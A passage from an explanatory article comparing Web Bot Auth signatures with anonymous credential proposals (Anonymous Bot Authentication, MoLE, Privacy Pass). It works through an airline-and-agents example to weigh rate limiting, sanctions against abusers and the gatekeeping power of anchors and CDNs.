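| 8 a.m. | Farewatch proves that it has an endorsement, with the marker 7f3a | A Guild member has asked for its first credential of the day |
| 9 a.m. | Tripfinder does the same, with the marker c209 | A second Guild member has asked |
| 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Farewatch makes 600 requests and Tripfinder makes 1,000 | Guild members have made 1,600 requests |
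| 3 p.m. | Tripfinder has used up its allowance and tries its endorsement again, with the marker c209 | This member has already had today's credential, so the airline refuses |
| Next morning | Both agents get new credentials, with new markers | Two Guild members have asked, but the airline can't match them to yesterday's two |

The airline enforced a separate limit on each agent without learning their names. A single shared limit for the Guild would have worked less well, because Tripfinder could have used up Farewatch's share.

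With only two members, though, the anonymity is weak. If Farewatch had made any requests between 8 and 9 a.m., the airline would have known they all came from one agent, because nobody else had a credential yet. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that software not use an endorsement or credential until enough others hold one like it. They also warn that when an agent presents a credential immediately after fetching it, the fetch and the presentation are easy to connect.

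A site could also recognize Farewatch by its IP address, if that stays the same, or by its searches, since few visitors look up the same twenty flights every hour. Anonymous credentials don't hide either of these.

They also don't fully solve the problem that Gillmor raised. The airline can't show false fares to Farewatch alone, but it can show them to every agent with a Guild credential. Rescorla and Barnes list serving separate content to bots and people as a use their system supports. Farewatch would see what a human sees only if the Guild also endorsed people, or if the airline accepted several anchors and couldn't tell which one had endorsed a visitor.

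MoLE comes closer to solving this for personal agents. An agent can present its user's own credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is making the request. If the agent misbehaves, that counts against the user's allowance. This could suit the accessibility tool, because the site would have less reason to treat a blind user's software as an intruder.

### What each approach allows

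The table assumes that a site uses only the signature or the credential. In practice, a site can combine either one with IP addresses and other evidence.

| Aim | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each agent's requests | Yes, for each address that signs | Yes, for each endorsement |
| Set different limits for two agents | Yes | Only if they have different anchors |
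| Keep a list of agents to allow or block | Yes | No, except by allowing or blocking whole anchors |
| Admit only agents that meet a condition, such as nonprofit status | Yes, if the site checks the condition itself | Yes, if an anchor checks it |
| Audit one agent's behaviour | Yes | No |
| Match an agent to its name in robots.txt | Yes, if the key is tied to a domain | No |
| Keep its standing when IP addresses change | Yes | Yes, but the standing belongs to the anchor's whole group |
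| Make visits that the site can't link to one another | No | Yes |

An anonymous agent can't build a reputation of its own, good or bad. This is partly an advantage for a newcomer, since it gets the same treatment on its first day as the anchor's oldest member. But an operator that has behaved well for ten years can't use its record to ask for better treatment.

### Why anonymity gets in the way of sanctions

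Suppose Tripfinder's agent places fifty false reservations for two seats each. If it signs with Web Bot Auth, the airline can trace all fifty to one address and block it. With anonymous credentials, the airline can't tell whether the reservations came from one agent or fifty. Rescorla and Barnes accept that any control that relies on knowing who the abuser is won't work with their system.

The airline could set limits that make hoarding difficult. MoLE lets a moderator change a credential's allowance, so the airline might deduct one unit for a fare search and 400 for a reservation. With 1,000 units a day, an agent could make two reservations and 200 searches. But the airline has to give everyone with the same anchor the same starting allowance, so an honest booking agent with 10,000 users would also be limited to two reservations a day.

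The airline can also punish misconduct it notices during a request by returning a smaller allowance or none. It can't do this for false reservations because it discovers them only when nobody pays, and by then it can't find the credential. Even if it caught the agent during the request, the agent could use its endorsement to get a new credential the next day.

Complaining to the Guild wouldn't help either, because Schlesinger and colleagues designed MoLE so that an anchor and a moderator can't identify an agent even if they pool their records. The Guild could expel Tripfinder only if it learned of the hoarding in some other way. The same design also protects Farewatch. If the Guild could trace an agent after a true complaint about hoarding, it could trace Farewatch after a false one, which the airline would have a motive to make.

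The airline's remaining option is to stop accepting the Guild's endorsements, which would also shut out Farewatch and every other member. The airline had the same problem with Victor and Tripfinder's other users.

Even this option becomes harder if the moderator can't tell which anchor endorsed an agent, because the airline then doesn't know which anchor to drop. Schlesinger and colleagues plan a way to measure how much abuse comes through each anchor, but that part of their draft is still marked "TODO".

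Abusers can also collect endorsements. If each endorsement allows 1,000 requests before the site cuts the agent off, an operator with five can make 5,000. At Rescorla and Barnes's example price of $100 each, fifty endorsements would cost $5,000, about ten times as much as fifty domains. That would deter some abusers, but a student with one small research crawler would also have to pay $100. Two operators who visit different sites could share their endorsements and exceed their limits. A thief who tries thousands of stolen passwords also becomes harder to spot, because the site can't link the attempts.

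Cloudflare has described the conflict in similar terms. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post from April, calls it a trilemma because a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity, while Anonymous Bot Authentication keeps it and can hold agents to account only as far as sites are willing to rely on anchors. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that the same post called for proving "behavior without proving identity", so Cloudflare doesn't always favour identification.

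### When the anchor becomes the gatekeeper

An anonymous agent needs approval from an anchor rather than from each site. The anchor has to know enough about the operator to vet it, so the operator isn't anonymous to the anchor. If every anchor that the airline accepts requires a registered company, a volunteer with a home-made archive can't get in, even if they could stay anonymous to the airline.

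Rescorla and Barnes would like agents to need only a few endorsements to reach most of the web. That is easiest with few anchors, but then a refusal by one of them is serious. With hundreds of anchors, a refused operator could apply elsewhere, but agents might keep meeting sites that require an endorsement the agents don't have, which Rescorla and Barnes consider the worst outcome. They suggest following the model of web certificates, where many authorities meet the same requirements and a site owner can choose any of them.

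Specialised anchors have a drawback too, because a small membership makes each member easier to identify. Newspapers might admit members of an anchor for public archives while refusing other crawlers. But if that anchor had only a dozen members, a newspaper could probably guess which one was visiting.

A large CDN could also act as its own anchor. Operators would have good reason to register with it, though not with a single small site. The CDN could then refuse to endorse Farewatch and shut it out of every site that accepted no other anchor. But if the airline asked the CDN to keep Farewatch off only the airline's site, the CDN couldn't use the credentials to do so unless it ran a separate moderator for the airline. Anonymous credentials would therefore protect Farewatch much better from a hostile site than from a hostile CDN.

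A dishonest anchor could also undermine agents' anonymity. If the Guild signed each member's endorsement with a different key, and the airline's moderator asked for proofs that named a particular key, together they could identify the visitor. Agents can guard against this by checking that everyone sees the same keys, for instance in a public log.

MoLE is designed to avoid a weakness in Privacy Pass, an earlier IETF system. In Privacy Pass, a visitor presents unlinkable tokens instead of a cookie that would let the site track them. One organisation vouches for the visitor and another, the issuer, supplies the tokens. To keep visitors private, many vouching organisations have to share an issuer and agree on its rules. This tends to concentrate power in a few issuers. A strict organisation also has little reason to share an issuer with a lax one, because sites would trust their tokens equally.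 In MoLE, each moderator decides which vouching organisations, called anchors, to trust, and the visitor's proof hides which anchor vouched for them.

MoLE also lets a moderator adjust an allowance over time, which Privacy Pass can't do while preserving privacy. Moderators can therefore accept an anchor with low standards, such as one that only asks for a solved CAPTCHA, and start its members on a small allowance. This could help newcomers considerably. But Schlesinger and colleagues concede that large moderators would still have an advantage. They see more of each client's behaviour, and a shared limit across many sites restricts an abuser more than separate limits at each one. Sites would therefore have a reason to choose the largest moderators, and CDNs are the largest candidates.

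### What exists so far

Unlike Web Bot Auth, which is in use, Anonymous Bot Authentication is still a proposal. Rescorla and Barnes published the latest version on 19 July 2026. They warn that it hasn't had significant security analysis, and they list no implementations. The working group hadn't adopted it by early September.

MoLE is at a similar stage. The architecture came out in July, along with a draft of the cryptographic protocols. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Jackson and Meunier, 2026) specifies the headers that would carry the credentials. No IETF group has adopted these individual drafts. Schlesinger announced plans to seek wider feedback at a side meeting during the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, and the IETF has since set up a mailing list for the work.

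Privacy Pass is further along, since the IETF has published its architecture as a finished document. But an operator like Farewatch's can't yet use anonymous credentials instead of a signature, because it would need an anchor willing to endorse bots and sites willing to accept the credentials. For now it has to sign its requests, rely on its IP address or try to pass as an ordinary browser.
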